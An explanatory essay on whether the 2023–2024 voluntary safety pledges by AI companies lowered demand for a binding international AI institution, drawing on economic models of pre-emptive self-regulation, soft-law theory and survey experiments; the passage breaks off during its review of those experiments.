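# Voluntary AI company commitments as a substitute for binding international institutions

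## The company pledges, the proposed institutions and the claim that one displaced the other

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a company about its own conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In 2023 and 2024 the leading AI developers gave governments two sets of safety pledges, one at the White House and one at a summit in Seoul. Between the two events they founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to work out common safety practices. Over the same period scholars, the UN Secretary-General and the heads of OpenAI were arguing for a binding international institution, meaning a treaty, or an agency under a treaty, that places legal duties on states and through them on companies. Governments did not create such an institution, though they did conclude a Council of Europe framework convention on AI and human rights in 2024. *International Agreements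 on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists that convention among initiatives that many researchers consider insufficient for the risks of advanced systems.

Observers disagree about whether the pledges had anything to do with that outcome. Some suspect displacement, meaning that the pledges lowered political demand for an institution that would otherwise have had more support. Political demand here means any pressure on governments to create binding rules, whether from voters, organised groups, legislators, officials or other states. The pledges may instead have laid groundwork by supplying content, habits or precedents that governments later use to make binding rules. Or they may have made no difference, because the institution was never close to being created.

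### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight pledges from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list was short, but Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought it covered most of the actors able to build systems at the frontier, that is, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. His remark is in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of staff comments on the announcement. The full wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In outline, the companies promised to:

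1. test new models by attacking them ("red-teaming"), with their own staff and with outsiders, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, self-replication and bias, among other things;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, and set up or join a forum for common standards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that hold a trained model's abilities, against hackers and insiders;
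4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. give users a way to recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance by watermarking;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and where people should not use them;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

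Under the scope clause, pledges that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than any already released. The White House named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that set this threshold, so the model-specific pledges applied to no publicly available product on the day of the announcement. The companies also promised little on some subjects. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the Oxford research centre GovAI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien noted that the text did not explain how a company would decide to release a model's weights publicly, or how bad red-teaming results would affect a decision to release. Paul Scharre, CNAS's director of studies, called the provision on weights "a gaping hole", since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

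Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their pledges. Some pledges called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the companies or hold them to account, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023). Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement mechanism either, but they noted that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices and has treated broken public promises as such before, so a company that ignored its pledges might face a case (Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*). "No legal penalty" therefore accurately describes the pledges themselves, with a small reservation for American consumer law.

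The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that the task would need new laws and oversight. The administration promised to pursue legislation at home, but with allies it promised to work on "a strong international code of conduct", which is soft law, meaning agreed norms that states or companies are expected to follow without any legal duty to do so. When it announced the pledges, the US government was therefore already aiming for binding rules in domestic policy but not in international policy.

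Eight more companies signed the pledges on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeated that the pledges were a bridge to government action. Its list of twenty governments that the administration had consulted about them included Japan, the UK, Kenya and Brazil, but not China.

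### The Frontier Model Forum

The second White House pledge called for a forum, and five days later, on 26 July 2023, four of the seven signatories (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched the Frontier Model Forum. Their founding statement (Anthropic, 2023) set four objectives: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and support applications that address large social problems. Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute. The companies wrote that they hoped to "support and feed into" existing government and multilateral efforts, and named the Hiroshima process of the G7 group of rich democracies, but did not mention an international agency.

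Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list in its *Publications*. Two years later the Forum still had the same six member firms, its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Inflection, the seventh of the original White House signatories, was not a member.

The Frontier Model Forum is small, and its member firms run it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) shows operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, and a board of six people, one from each member firm. The Forum's output is mostly technical: briefs on setting risk thresholds, reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, and a March 2025 agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It also supports a research fund of about $12 million, to which its founders and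 several philanthropists contributed.

When the Forum launched, a *Fortune* headline described it as possibly the first true AI lobby, and Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told the reporter that any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying (Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*). The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* says the Forum provides public benefits and does not lobby. Each description can be true under its own definition of lobbying. The Forum has sent comments to US agencies on draft standards and on the government's AI Action Plan, which fits Fagan's broad definition but is very different from campaigning against a treaty.

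### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, went further than the White House text in one respect, by addressing what a company should do if its tests found something bad. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They included all seven original White House companies, as well as new firms from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

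In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, and describe the measures that would keep risks below those thresholds. In the central promise, paragraph IV, each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risks below its thresholds.

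That is a serious promise on its face, and no White House pledge resembles it. But each company sets its own thresholds, "with input from trusted actors", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change in public. They promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In a separate passage they reaffirmed the eight White House pledges almost item by item, so ten months after July 2023 an American list became part of a document with signatories on three continents.

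The text leaves one small opening for binding law, because the companies agreed that the thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. No such agreement set a risk threshold for frontier models at the time, but the pledge would have applied to a future one that did.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that signatories were added on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve of the twenty that had published a safety framework by December 2025.

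### The agency, the certificate and the treaty

Most of the proposals for international institutions came in the half year around the White House announcement. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, for the most powerful AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in June that he was "favourable to the idea", as The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* reported. On 18 July, three days before the White House event, he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls "from some Member States" for a new UN entity. He offered three different models and left the choice to the member states. The models were the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets aviation standards, and the Intergovernmental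 Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does not regulate (Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*).

Scholars worked out the designs in more detail. In the same month, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance, using audits, certificates or licences. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Co-author Robert Trager also led a separate proposal for an international body to certify whole jurisdictions. States could then refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that fail ICAO's standards. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted treaty text in *An international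 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), including the closing article that makes the text equally authentic in six languages.

Most of these plans use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models need oversight. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would begin regulating at 10<sup>21</sup> operations and Trager's group at 10<sup>24</sup>. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 10<sup>25</sup>, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked for reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. The draft treaty's threshold was therefore ten thousand times lower than the EU's. Some proposals also set a second threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, a restriction far stricter than any in a government's AI law.

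### Two senses of "substitute"

A pledge can substitute for an institution in two ways that are easy to confuse. It is a political substitute if it lowers demand for the institution, and a functional substitute if it does the institution's job, keeping the risks under control with or without a treaty.

Ho and colleagues list four tasks under international rulemaking and enforcement, which are useful for judging whether the pledges are a substitute in the functional sense. The pledges do most on the first task, setting safety norms and standards. The Forum publishes guidance, and the Seoul signatories share a common outline for their frameworks, though each company sets its own thresholds. The Forum's technical reports also give some help with the second task, putting standards into practice, at least for companies that want it. The pledges do very little on the third, monitoring compliance.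 A Seoul signatory must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its adherence, so a company could answer that they take no part and still have kept its pledge. On the fourth, controlling inputs such as chips, data and models, the companies promised only to guard their own model weights.

Treaties also differ from voluntary commitments in coverage, because a treaty reaches companies through their governments, including companies that never volunteered. Fist said in the CNAS comments that so many actors can build narrower AI systems that collecting voluntary promises from all of them would be close to impossible. As the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls, the same difficulty arises for models that were once at the frontier.

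How far the pledges fall short of an international institution depends on the institution. They are a weak substitute for an agency with inspectors in data centres. But Ho and colleagues describe a range of institutions, and at the least intrusive end states report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The Seoul commitments, with their published frameworks and public updates, are fairly close to that, except that companies do the reporting and no state has a duty to make them report.

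The two senses of "substitute" also affect how much displacement would matter. If the pledges did what a treaty is meant to do, and did it well, it would be reasonable for demand for a treaty to fall. Displacement would be worrying if a pledge satisfied voters and officials without doing most of what a treaty would do. A pledge that fails conspicuously might increase the demand for law, in which case it would be a substitute in neither sense.

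### Three readings of the same events

In July 2023, displacement was more a worry than a thesis. Ee and O'Brien wrote that it remained to be seen whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation of AI". Michael Depp of CNAS complained that the administration had so far responded "mostly with nonbinding statements or voluntary frameworks", and said that moving beyond them would take congressional action and an international agreement that contained more than principles. Neither piece explains how pledges would displace binding rules, but one mechanism is easy to imagine. Officials under pressure to act can announce a pledge within weeks, whereas a treaty would take years. Voters and legislators would then think someone was handling the problem and feel less urgency about calls for an agency.

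The companies need not have planned that sequence. Scholars use the term pre-emptive self-regulation when firms restrain themselves to make stricter public rules less likely, so the term implies a motive, while displacement concerns only the effect. Companies might have meant their pledges sincerely and still weakened a treaty campaign, or they might have hoped to stop regulation and failed. In his interview with Confino, Fagan thought the motive mattered less than one might suppose. He put the burden of preventing undue influence on the policymaker, because companies will always know more than regulators about a new technology and will always speak for their shareholders.

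The groundwork reading had the most official support, since the White House itself held it. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had given it an international form, suggesting that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what an international agency "might one day require" and that individual countries could then put those parts into law. The proposal's weak point is that it gives no date or trigger for moving from one stage to the next. Scharre's comment for CNAS also treated the pledges as groundwork, but with a condition. He called them a valuable first step and added that the step "must lead towards future binding regulations". Someone who held that view in 2023 could conclude a few years later that the condition had not been met, which would bring them close to the displacement camp.

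People who hold the third reading focus on states. Two of Scharre's colleagues doubted that an international body would work, for reasons unconnected with the pledges. Noah Greene argued that intergovernmental organisations move too slowly to develop significant standards for AI, citing the UN's long and unproductive talks on autonomous weapons, and suggested that American diplomats might spend their time better on bilateral work. Bill Drexel called multilateral agencies "slow, blunt instruments" and thought the divergence in values between the United States and China would make cooperation harder still. He added that, historically, the political will to constrain a dangerous technology has often come only after a near miss. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a milder view, that AI governance may grow into a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping bodies,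 instead of a single agency. Ho and colleagues, who were sympathetic to the proposals, also warned that states might stay out of a strict agreement for fear that rivals would cheat undetected or that inspectors would steal their secrets.

If this is right, then in July 2023 there was no treaty for the pledges to displace. The argument is strong for that month but weaker for later years, because support for an institution can grow, and the pledges could have prevented some of that growth even if support was low at the start. Drexel's remark about near misses makes the question harder still to settle, because a real test of whether pledges absorb demand for an institution might be possible only after an accident has created that demand.

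Each reading could also hold in some settings but not others. Pledges could help bring about national laws but do nothing for a treaty, which is roughly what one would expect given that the White House sought legislation at home and a code of conduct abroad.

Each reading does commit its holders to different expectations, and these can be checked.

| Evidence | If displacement happened | If groundwork happened | If there was no effect |
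|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | People who hear about pledges want binding rules less | Support holds or grows as rules come to look workable | Hearing about pledges changes nothing |
| Official statements | Officials cite pledges as a reason to wait, or stop asking for an agency | Officials treat pledges as a draft and set about legislating | Officials give other reasons for refusing, such as rivalry with China, and gave them before July 2023 |
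| Lobbying | Companies point to their pledges when they oppose bills or treaties | Companies ask legislators to make the pledged practices compulsory | Companies' positions on binding rules are the same with or without pledges |
| Later law | Rules come later or weaker where pledges were most prominent | Statutes reuse the pledges' terms and methods | National politics explains the laws, and treaties stall in areas without pledges too |

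The absence of a treaty, which started the argument, fits both the first and the last column, so it cannot decide between them. Later law is also ambiguous. When a statute repeats a pledge, the pledge looks like groundwork for it, but a legislature that has written existing company practice into law may then be unwilling to pass anything stricter, and the pledge would have displaced stricter rules indirectly. Telling the two apart requires knowing which stricter proposal was under discussion when the pledge was made, who had been backing it, and what reasons they gave if they dropped it.

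## Models of firms that regulate themselves to avoid regulation

A company's political gain from a pledge depends mainly on how much the pledge lowers the chance of a law. Economists have modelled this since the 1990s, mostly with polluting factories in mind, and have worked out when self-restraint benefits a firm and when it also benefits the public. None of their models includes a treaty, so applying them to an international institution takes an extra step.

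### Keeping opponents out of politics

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that organising and lobbying for less pollution is costly for consumers. Consumers will do it only if they expect the resulting law to be worth more to them than the campaign costs. Firms can therefore keep consumers from lobbying by voluntarily cutting pollution until the further improvement from a law is worth slightly less than the campaign would cost.

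For example, suppose a law would be worth 20 to consumers and a successful campaign for it would cost them 8. They would campaign and end up with 12. If the firms voluntarily make improvements worth 13, the law would add only 7, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the consumers don't campaign. They are slightly better off than with the law (13 rather than 12), and the firms have changed less than the law would have required. If the campaign cost 25, the consumers would not campaign in any case, and the firms would have no political reason to improve.

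In this sense pre-emptive self-regulation can leave both sides better off, but consumers gain only because they no longer have to pay for a campaign. Someone who would never have joined the campaign but would have benefited from the law is worse off, getting 13 instead of 20. With an AI treaty, most of the world's population is probably in that position. Both sides also gain only if the improvements are real. A factory that has fitted a filter has already made an improvement, whereas a company that promises to withhold a dangerous model has not yet had to withhold one.

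Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals and found that a greater threat of regulation led firms to reduce them. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups. That is a reasonable proxy, but places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution, and firms might be responding to them rather than to the threat of regulation.

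The model assumes that opponents lose interest in regulation when firms make voluntary concessions. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested this assumption in experiments on voters, activists and officials.

### Agreements that no court can enforce

A firm may also restrain itself because a government has asked it to. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models this situation with a regulator, a polluter and a legislature. The regulator wants the best outcome for society and offers the polluter an agreement to cut emissions by a set amount. If the polluter refuses, or signs the agreement and then breaks it, the regulator asks the legislature for a compulsory limit. The polluter can lobby the legislator with the deciding vote by offering campaign contributions, so the limit will be weaker than the regulator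 would like.

If polluters always kept their agreements, both they and the regulator would gain from signing one. The polluter would accept a target somewhat stricter than the law to avoid the cost of lobbying, and the regulator would avoid a law weakened by lobbying. Society would benefit more than it would from legislation, though less than the ideal.

But almost no real agreements of this kind are legally binding, so Glachant drops that assumption. The only punishment for a breach is then the law itself, arriving late. The polluter keeps its word only if

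*cost of keeping the agreement ≤ δ × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying)*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight the polluter gives to future costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the law and the lobbying would together cost 60 and that δ is 0.8, so the same cost later counts as 48 today. The polluter will keep an agreement that costs 40. It will break one that costs 55, but it will still sign it, because signing postpones the law and the postponement is worth 12. In Glachant's model a polluter is willing to sign any agreement at all. Its signature therefore tells the regulator nothing about whether it means to comply.

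The welfare results are mixed, because a legislature's resistance to lobbying has two opposite effects. It leads to a stricter law, which makes an agreement less necessary, but the prospect of a stricter law also gives the polluter more reason to honour an agreement. In the 2004 version, agreements do better than legislation when the legislature resists lobbying and the polluter is patient, or when the legislature is easy to lobby and the polluter is impatient. According to the abstract of the published article, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007), however, agreements can do better when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. The two versions seem to conflict over impatient polluters, so that part of the theory is little help in judging AI companies, which might well be impatient in a race for customers.

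The compliance condition is more useful. The White House pledges resemble the agreements in Glachant's model, since they carried no penalty and the administration promised to pursue legislation. But in the model, the regulator can see whether the polluter has complied and can then start the legislative process. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the AI companies complied, and a president cannot count on Congress to pass a bill. Both differences make it more attractive for companies to sign in order to delay legislation.

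### The waiting game

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models a firm, a regulator and an activist group. At any moment, the firm can restrain itself, the regulator can impose a rule, and the activist group can start or stop a boycott. Both the firm and the regulator prefer self-restraint to a public rule, which would mean paperwork for the firm and monitoring costs for the regulator. But the firm's first choice is the status quo, which the regulator likes least.

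Leave out the activists for a moment. If the firm were sure to act soon, the regulator would wait for it. If the regulator were sure to wait, the firm would do nothing. The only stable outcome is one in which each side acts at random, at a steady rate per year:

- the firm restrains itself at the rate *r(s − q)/q*;
- the regulator imposes a rule at the rate *rc/k*.

Here *r* is the discount rate, *c* is the yearly cost of restraint to the firm, and *k* is the extra yearly cost of a public rule to the firm. The regulator values restraint at *s* a year and spends *q* a year administering a rule.

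With invented values of 5% for *r*, 10 for *c*, 5 for *k*, 10 for *s* and 4 for *q*, the firm restrains itself at a rate of 7.5% a year and the regulator acts at a rate of 10%. The wait for one of them to act lasts 5.7 years on average and has a 57% chance of ending in a public rule. If the firm had no credible way to restrain itself, the regulator would impose the rule immediately. Having that option benefits the firm and leaves the regulator no better or worse off, because the chance of a cheaper solution exactly offsets the delay. The activists, who want either kind of restraint as soon as possible, lose about 22% of what an immediate rule would have been worth to them.

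Raising the regulator's administrative cost from 4 to 8 lengthens the average wait to 8.9 years. It also raises the chance of an eventual public rule to 89%, which Egorov and Harstad call perverse. The firm knows that the regulator is reluctant, so it becomes less willing to regulate itself first. An international inspectorate would presumably cost more to set up than a national rule, so by this logic the delay should be longer, provided that some authority was eventually able and willing to act.

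When the model includes a regulator, the possibility of self-restraint helps the firm and hurts the activists. Without a regulator, the activists can only boycott, and the effect reverses because the possibility of self-restraint gives them something to demand. In 2023 national legislatures could regulate AI companies, but no international body could. The same pledge might therefore have hurt campaigners at home, where the alternative was a law, and helped them internationally, where the alternative was nothing. I would not push this argument too far, since the international half needs a boycott that really hurts the companies.

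 Self-restraint in the model is also permanent, whereas the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach.

In the 2017 published version, Egorov and Harstad note that their predictions fit the familiar contrast between the United States, which has more self-regulation and activism, and Europe, which has more public regulation.

### When a pledge pays

In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), firms join voluntary agreements because of the threat of legislation, and the probability of a law is fixed. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) lets the firm change that probability. The regulator has to gather evidence and make a case to legislators, and the more effort she makes, the more likely a law becomes. If the firm has already cleaned up somewhat, a law would achieve less, so she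 shifts her effort to more urgent problems and the probability falls. The firm can have this effect without deceiving or lobbying anyone.

Avoiding a rule justifies a pledge, then, if

*cost of the pledge < fall in the probability of the rule × cost of the rule*.

The following numbers are invented, and assume that a domestic rule and a treaty would cost the company the same.

| | Domestic rule | Treaty |
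|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company if adopted | 100 | 100 |
| Probability without the pledge | 40% | 5% |
| Probability with the pledge | 15% | 2% |
| Expected saving | 25 | 3 |
| Cost of the pledge | 10 | 10 |
| Net gain from the pledge | 15 | −7 |

The pledge easily pays for itself if it helps the firm avoid the domestic rule. If it helps avoid only the treaty, the firm loses money, and even a pledge that removed all risk of a treaty would save just 5. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm that has already cleaned up a little has less left to do if the law passes. This lowers the effective cost of the pledge to 8.5 in the domestic case and 9.8 in the treaty case, which changes neither conclusion.

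If companies thought this way, they may have displaced a treaty as a by-product of avoiding domestic law. A company would make the pledge with its own legislature in mind, but foreign ministries and treaty campaigners would hear about it too. The effect on the treaty is a small bonus for the company but a large loss for people who want a treaty, because a fall in its probability from 5% to 2% removes more than half of its chances. A lack of company documents about stopping a treaty would therefore be weak evidence against displacement.

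The inference is sensitive to the assumption of equal costs. If a pledge costs 10 and lowers the probability of a treaty by three percentage points, it pays for itself once the treaty would cost more than about 333. Some of the 2023 proposals could have cost a frontier developer that much, particularly those that reserved the largest models for a joint international laboratory. However, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, assume that the more a measure would cost an industry, the harder the industry fights it and the less likely it is to pass. The most expensive treaties would then also be the least likely, so companies would have less risk to remove by making a pledge.

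Companies also share the benefit of a pledge, while each bears its own costs. Suppose one company's decision to stay out raises the probability of the domestic rule from 15% to 18%. The company loses 3 in expectation but saves the 10 that the pledge would have cost, so it would rather let the others pledge. Most of these models avoid this problem because they treat the industry as a single firm. The US government may help companies solve it by inviting them to the White House together and publishing the list of signatories.

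Restraint can also lead a firm to support regulation. Egorov and Harstad describe a model by Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant in which activists force individual firms to cut emissions, and those firms then want the law to impose the same cost on their competitors. Voluntary AI commitments could lay the groundwork for binding international rules in the same way, because a company that has accepted costly precautions may want foreign rivals to bear them too. A company that had only pledged to continue its existing practice would not have this reason to want a law.

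In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, whether the public gains from pre-emption depends on what else the regulator can do. If her only tool is legislation, early restraint makes both her and the firm better off. The law becomes less likely, but if it fails the public still has some protection, and she has spent less effort on it. If she can negotiate an agreement before going to the legislature, early restraint weakens her threat to legislate, so she settles for a lower target than she would otherwise have obtained, and society is worse off. Both results assume the regulator can affect the chance of a law. If she can affect only how strict it is, self-regulation leaves welfare unchanged.

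The AI pledges are closer to the case with negotiation, since companies made them to governments. On this model, the right comparison is with the agreement the same governments could have reached if the companies had offered nothing beforehand, but that agreement is hard to observe.

### Agreements that follow a failed law

Lyon and Maxwell doubted that voluntary programmes always head off a law, because American officials often used them when no law was likely. Their main example is President Clinton's climate policy. His administration proposed an energy tax in early 1993 but withdrew it by June after industry groups organised against it. The climate plan it released that October relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told Lyon and Maxwell that the agency typically used such programmes when it had no statutory authority to act, and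 none mentioned the threat of regulation as important. Companies joined for technical advice and similar modest benefits.

In the model built on this history, firms first choose whether to adopt a clean technology on their own. The regulator then proposes a pollution tax. If the tax fails for political reasons, she can instead offer a small subsidy to firms that clean up voluntarily. The tax is the stronger instrument, partly because it drives out firms whose pollution does more harm than their profits are worth.

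This model is the economists' counterpart to the view that the AI pledges made no difference. The order of events can help distinguish it from displacement, in which a voluntary programme prevents binding rules. The energy tax had failed four months before the climate plan appeared, so the plan cannot have caused its defeat. The AI treaty proposals had only just begun to circulate when the White House announced its pledges, so dates alone cannot settle that case. A voluntary programme that follows one defeat might also make the next attempt at regulation less likely, a possibility that Lyon and Maxwell's single-round game leaves out.

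### Soft law and empty institutions

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal address similar questions without a formal model. They treat the hardness of law as a matter of degree along three dimensions: how binding the obligation is, how precise it is, and how far states delegate interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Softer arrangements are easier to agree on, require states to give up less sovereignty, and let them learn about a problem before they commit themselves. Soft law can also lead to hard law, which is the theory behind the groundwork reading. But Abbott and Snidal think states often prefer soft law for its own sake, so their argument doesn't guarantee that hard law will follow. The Seoul commitments are soft on all three dimensions, and softest on delegation, because each company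 interprets its own promise.

Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack replied in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that hard and soft law can also work against each other. Where powerful states broadly agree, soft law tends to build on hard law or lead up to it. Where they disagree about how to divide the benefits and burdens, each side promotes the forum and the kind of rule that suits it, and may use soft law to weaken binding rules it dislikes. Their main case is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified crops. Rivalry between the United States and China over AI seems to fit the antagonistic pattern, but only loosely, because Shaffer and Pollack had in mind soft rules that compete with binding ones already in force, and in 2023 no treaty set limits on frontier models.

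Radoslav Dimitrov went further in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020), arguing that governments sometimes create international bodies designed not to produce policy. Such a body can hide a failed negotiation by giving an impression of progress. It can also take the place of a working institution, since governments can point to it when people demand action. His examples, which include the UN Forum on Forests, are bodies that states created, so the argument doesn't fit company pledges exactly. But a summit that ends with sixteen companies signing pledges also gives officials something to point to.

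Dimitrov's idea of empty institutions is hard to apply because a young institution can look the same as an empty one, with no inspectors, budget or powers. Abbott and Snidal would expect a soft arrangement to start that way, while Dimitrov would take the same features as signs that its creators wanted nothing more. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the creators intended and whether they resisted later attempts to add powers. The text of a weak pledge seldom provides that evidence.

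### Voluntary commitments in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal model of AI development and reaches a favourable conclusion about voluntary commitments. In the model, pairs of developers race through about a hundred rounds of work towards a large prize, choosing in each round whether to work safely. Only safe work carries an extra cost, and in the main example unsafe work is 50% faster. An unsafe winner risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best strategy.

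At that speed advantage, governance is needed when the probability of disaster is between roughly 33% and 78%. Above this range, developers choose safety on their own. Within it, they would do better if everyone were safe, but they end up cutting corners. Below it, they earn more as a group by taking the risk, so Han and colleagues count any punishment of risk-taking there as over-regulation. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If outsiders were harmed too, as in the accidents that treaty advocates worry about, safety would be worth enforcing at much lower probabilities of disaster.

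Developers in the model can also promise each other to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down, and a partner that does so also loses some speed. Developers that never promised are not punished. Adding promises led to less unsafe work in the middle range than punishment alone, and left developers free to take risks where the risks were low. However, when punishing a violator slowed the punisher just as much, some developers promised safety and then ignored it. Han and colleagues conclude that participants need an effective way to punish violators, and suggest that one way might be to damage their public reputation.

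The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 meet that condition poorly. No signatory can slow down another that breaks its word, and neither text created an outside body that could. Apart from a possible case under American consumer law, the main penalty is damage to reputation. Customers, employees and governments can all turn against a company, but they must first notice the breach, which is difficult when the company judges its own compliance. In the model, by contrast, a developer can see when its partner has worked unsafely.

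The pledges also lack the model's reciprocity. In the model, developers who commit develop AI safely only when their partners have committed too. The White House and Seoul signatories made their promises regardless of what their rivals did, so any signatory that complied while its rivals did not was at a competitive disadvantage.

Han and colleagues use "voluntary" to describe the decision to join. They describe the agreement as binding once two developers have joined, and suggest legal contracts to secure compliance. They also suggest that an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, could punish violations. In that case the agreement works much like a treaty, since states can choose not to join a treaty but accept duties and consequences if they do. The result therefore supports an international institution with optional membership more strongly than it supports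 the pledges that companies actually made.

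## Survey experiments and polls on public demand for binding rules

To test whether people press less hard for a law once firms have made concessions, researchers have told participants about companies' voluntary efforts and then asked how much they want the government to act. Most of these experiments concern the environment. No published experiment seems to have measured how learning about an AI company's safety pledge affects people's support for binding rules. Applying the existing results to AI pledges therefore means extrapolating from subjects such as plastic bottles and insecticides.

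### Experiments on company promises

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Stanford researchers Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, reports experiments on voters, government officials and environmental activists, the last group reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. According to Malhotra's (2019) summary, the team first asked people how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. The programmes were either deep (70% recycled content in the containers) or shallow (30%), and covered either every company in the industry or only half.

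Even modest programmes lowered support for stricter government rules in all three groups, and the number of companies that joined mattered more than how much they promised. In Malhotra's simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed 68% of the time if companies did nothing, 16% if the whole industry adopted a shallow programme, and 4% if it adopted a deep one. The shallow programme thus cut their success rate by 52 percentage points, and the deep one by 64. The simulations do not estimate the chance that a real bill will pass.

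The effect also depends on how many companies join. In the 2017 working paper of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, the team found the effect only when nearly all companies joined, but in the published article they wrote that it was strongest when all of them did.

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much less crowding out. They ran two preregistered studies with a total of more than 2,800 Americans, using real company promises. In the first study, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before giving their views on a bottle-deposit bill. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. Some participants also learned that Coca-Cola supported or opposed the bill. Those who had read about the pledges thought the company more moral and credible, but they were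 no more swayed by its position than other participants were.

In the second study, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinion as easy to move as possible. They chose a fairly obscure subject on which Malhotra's team had found its largest effect, neonicotinoid insecticides, which harm bees. They described Walmart's efforts, added the backing of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and gave every participant arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose slightly. It was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read about Walmart than among those who had not, and about 5 points higher when the researchers compared the same people's answers.

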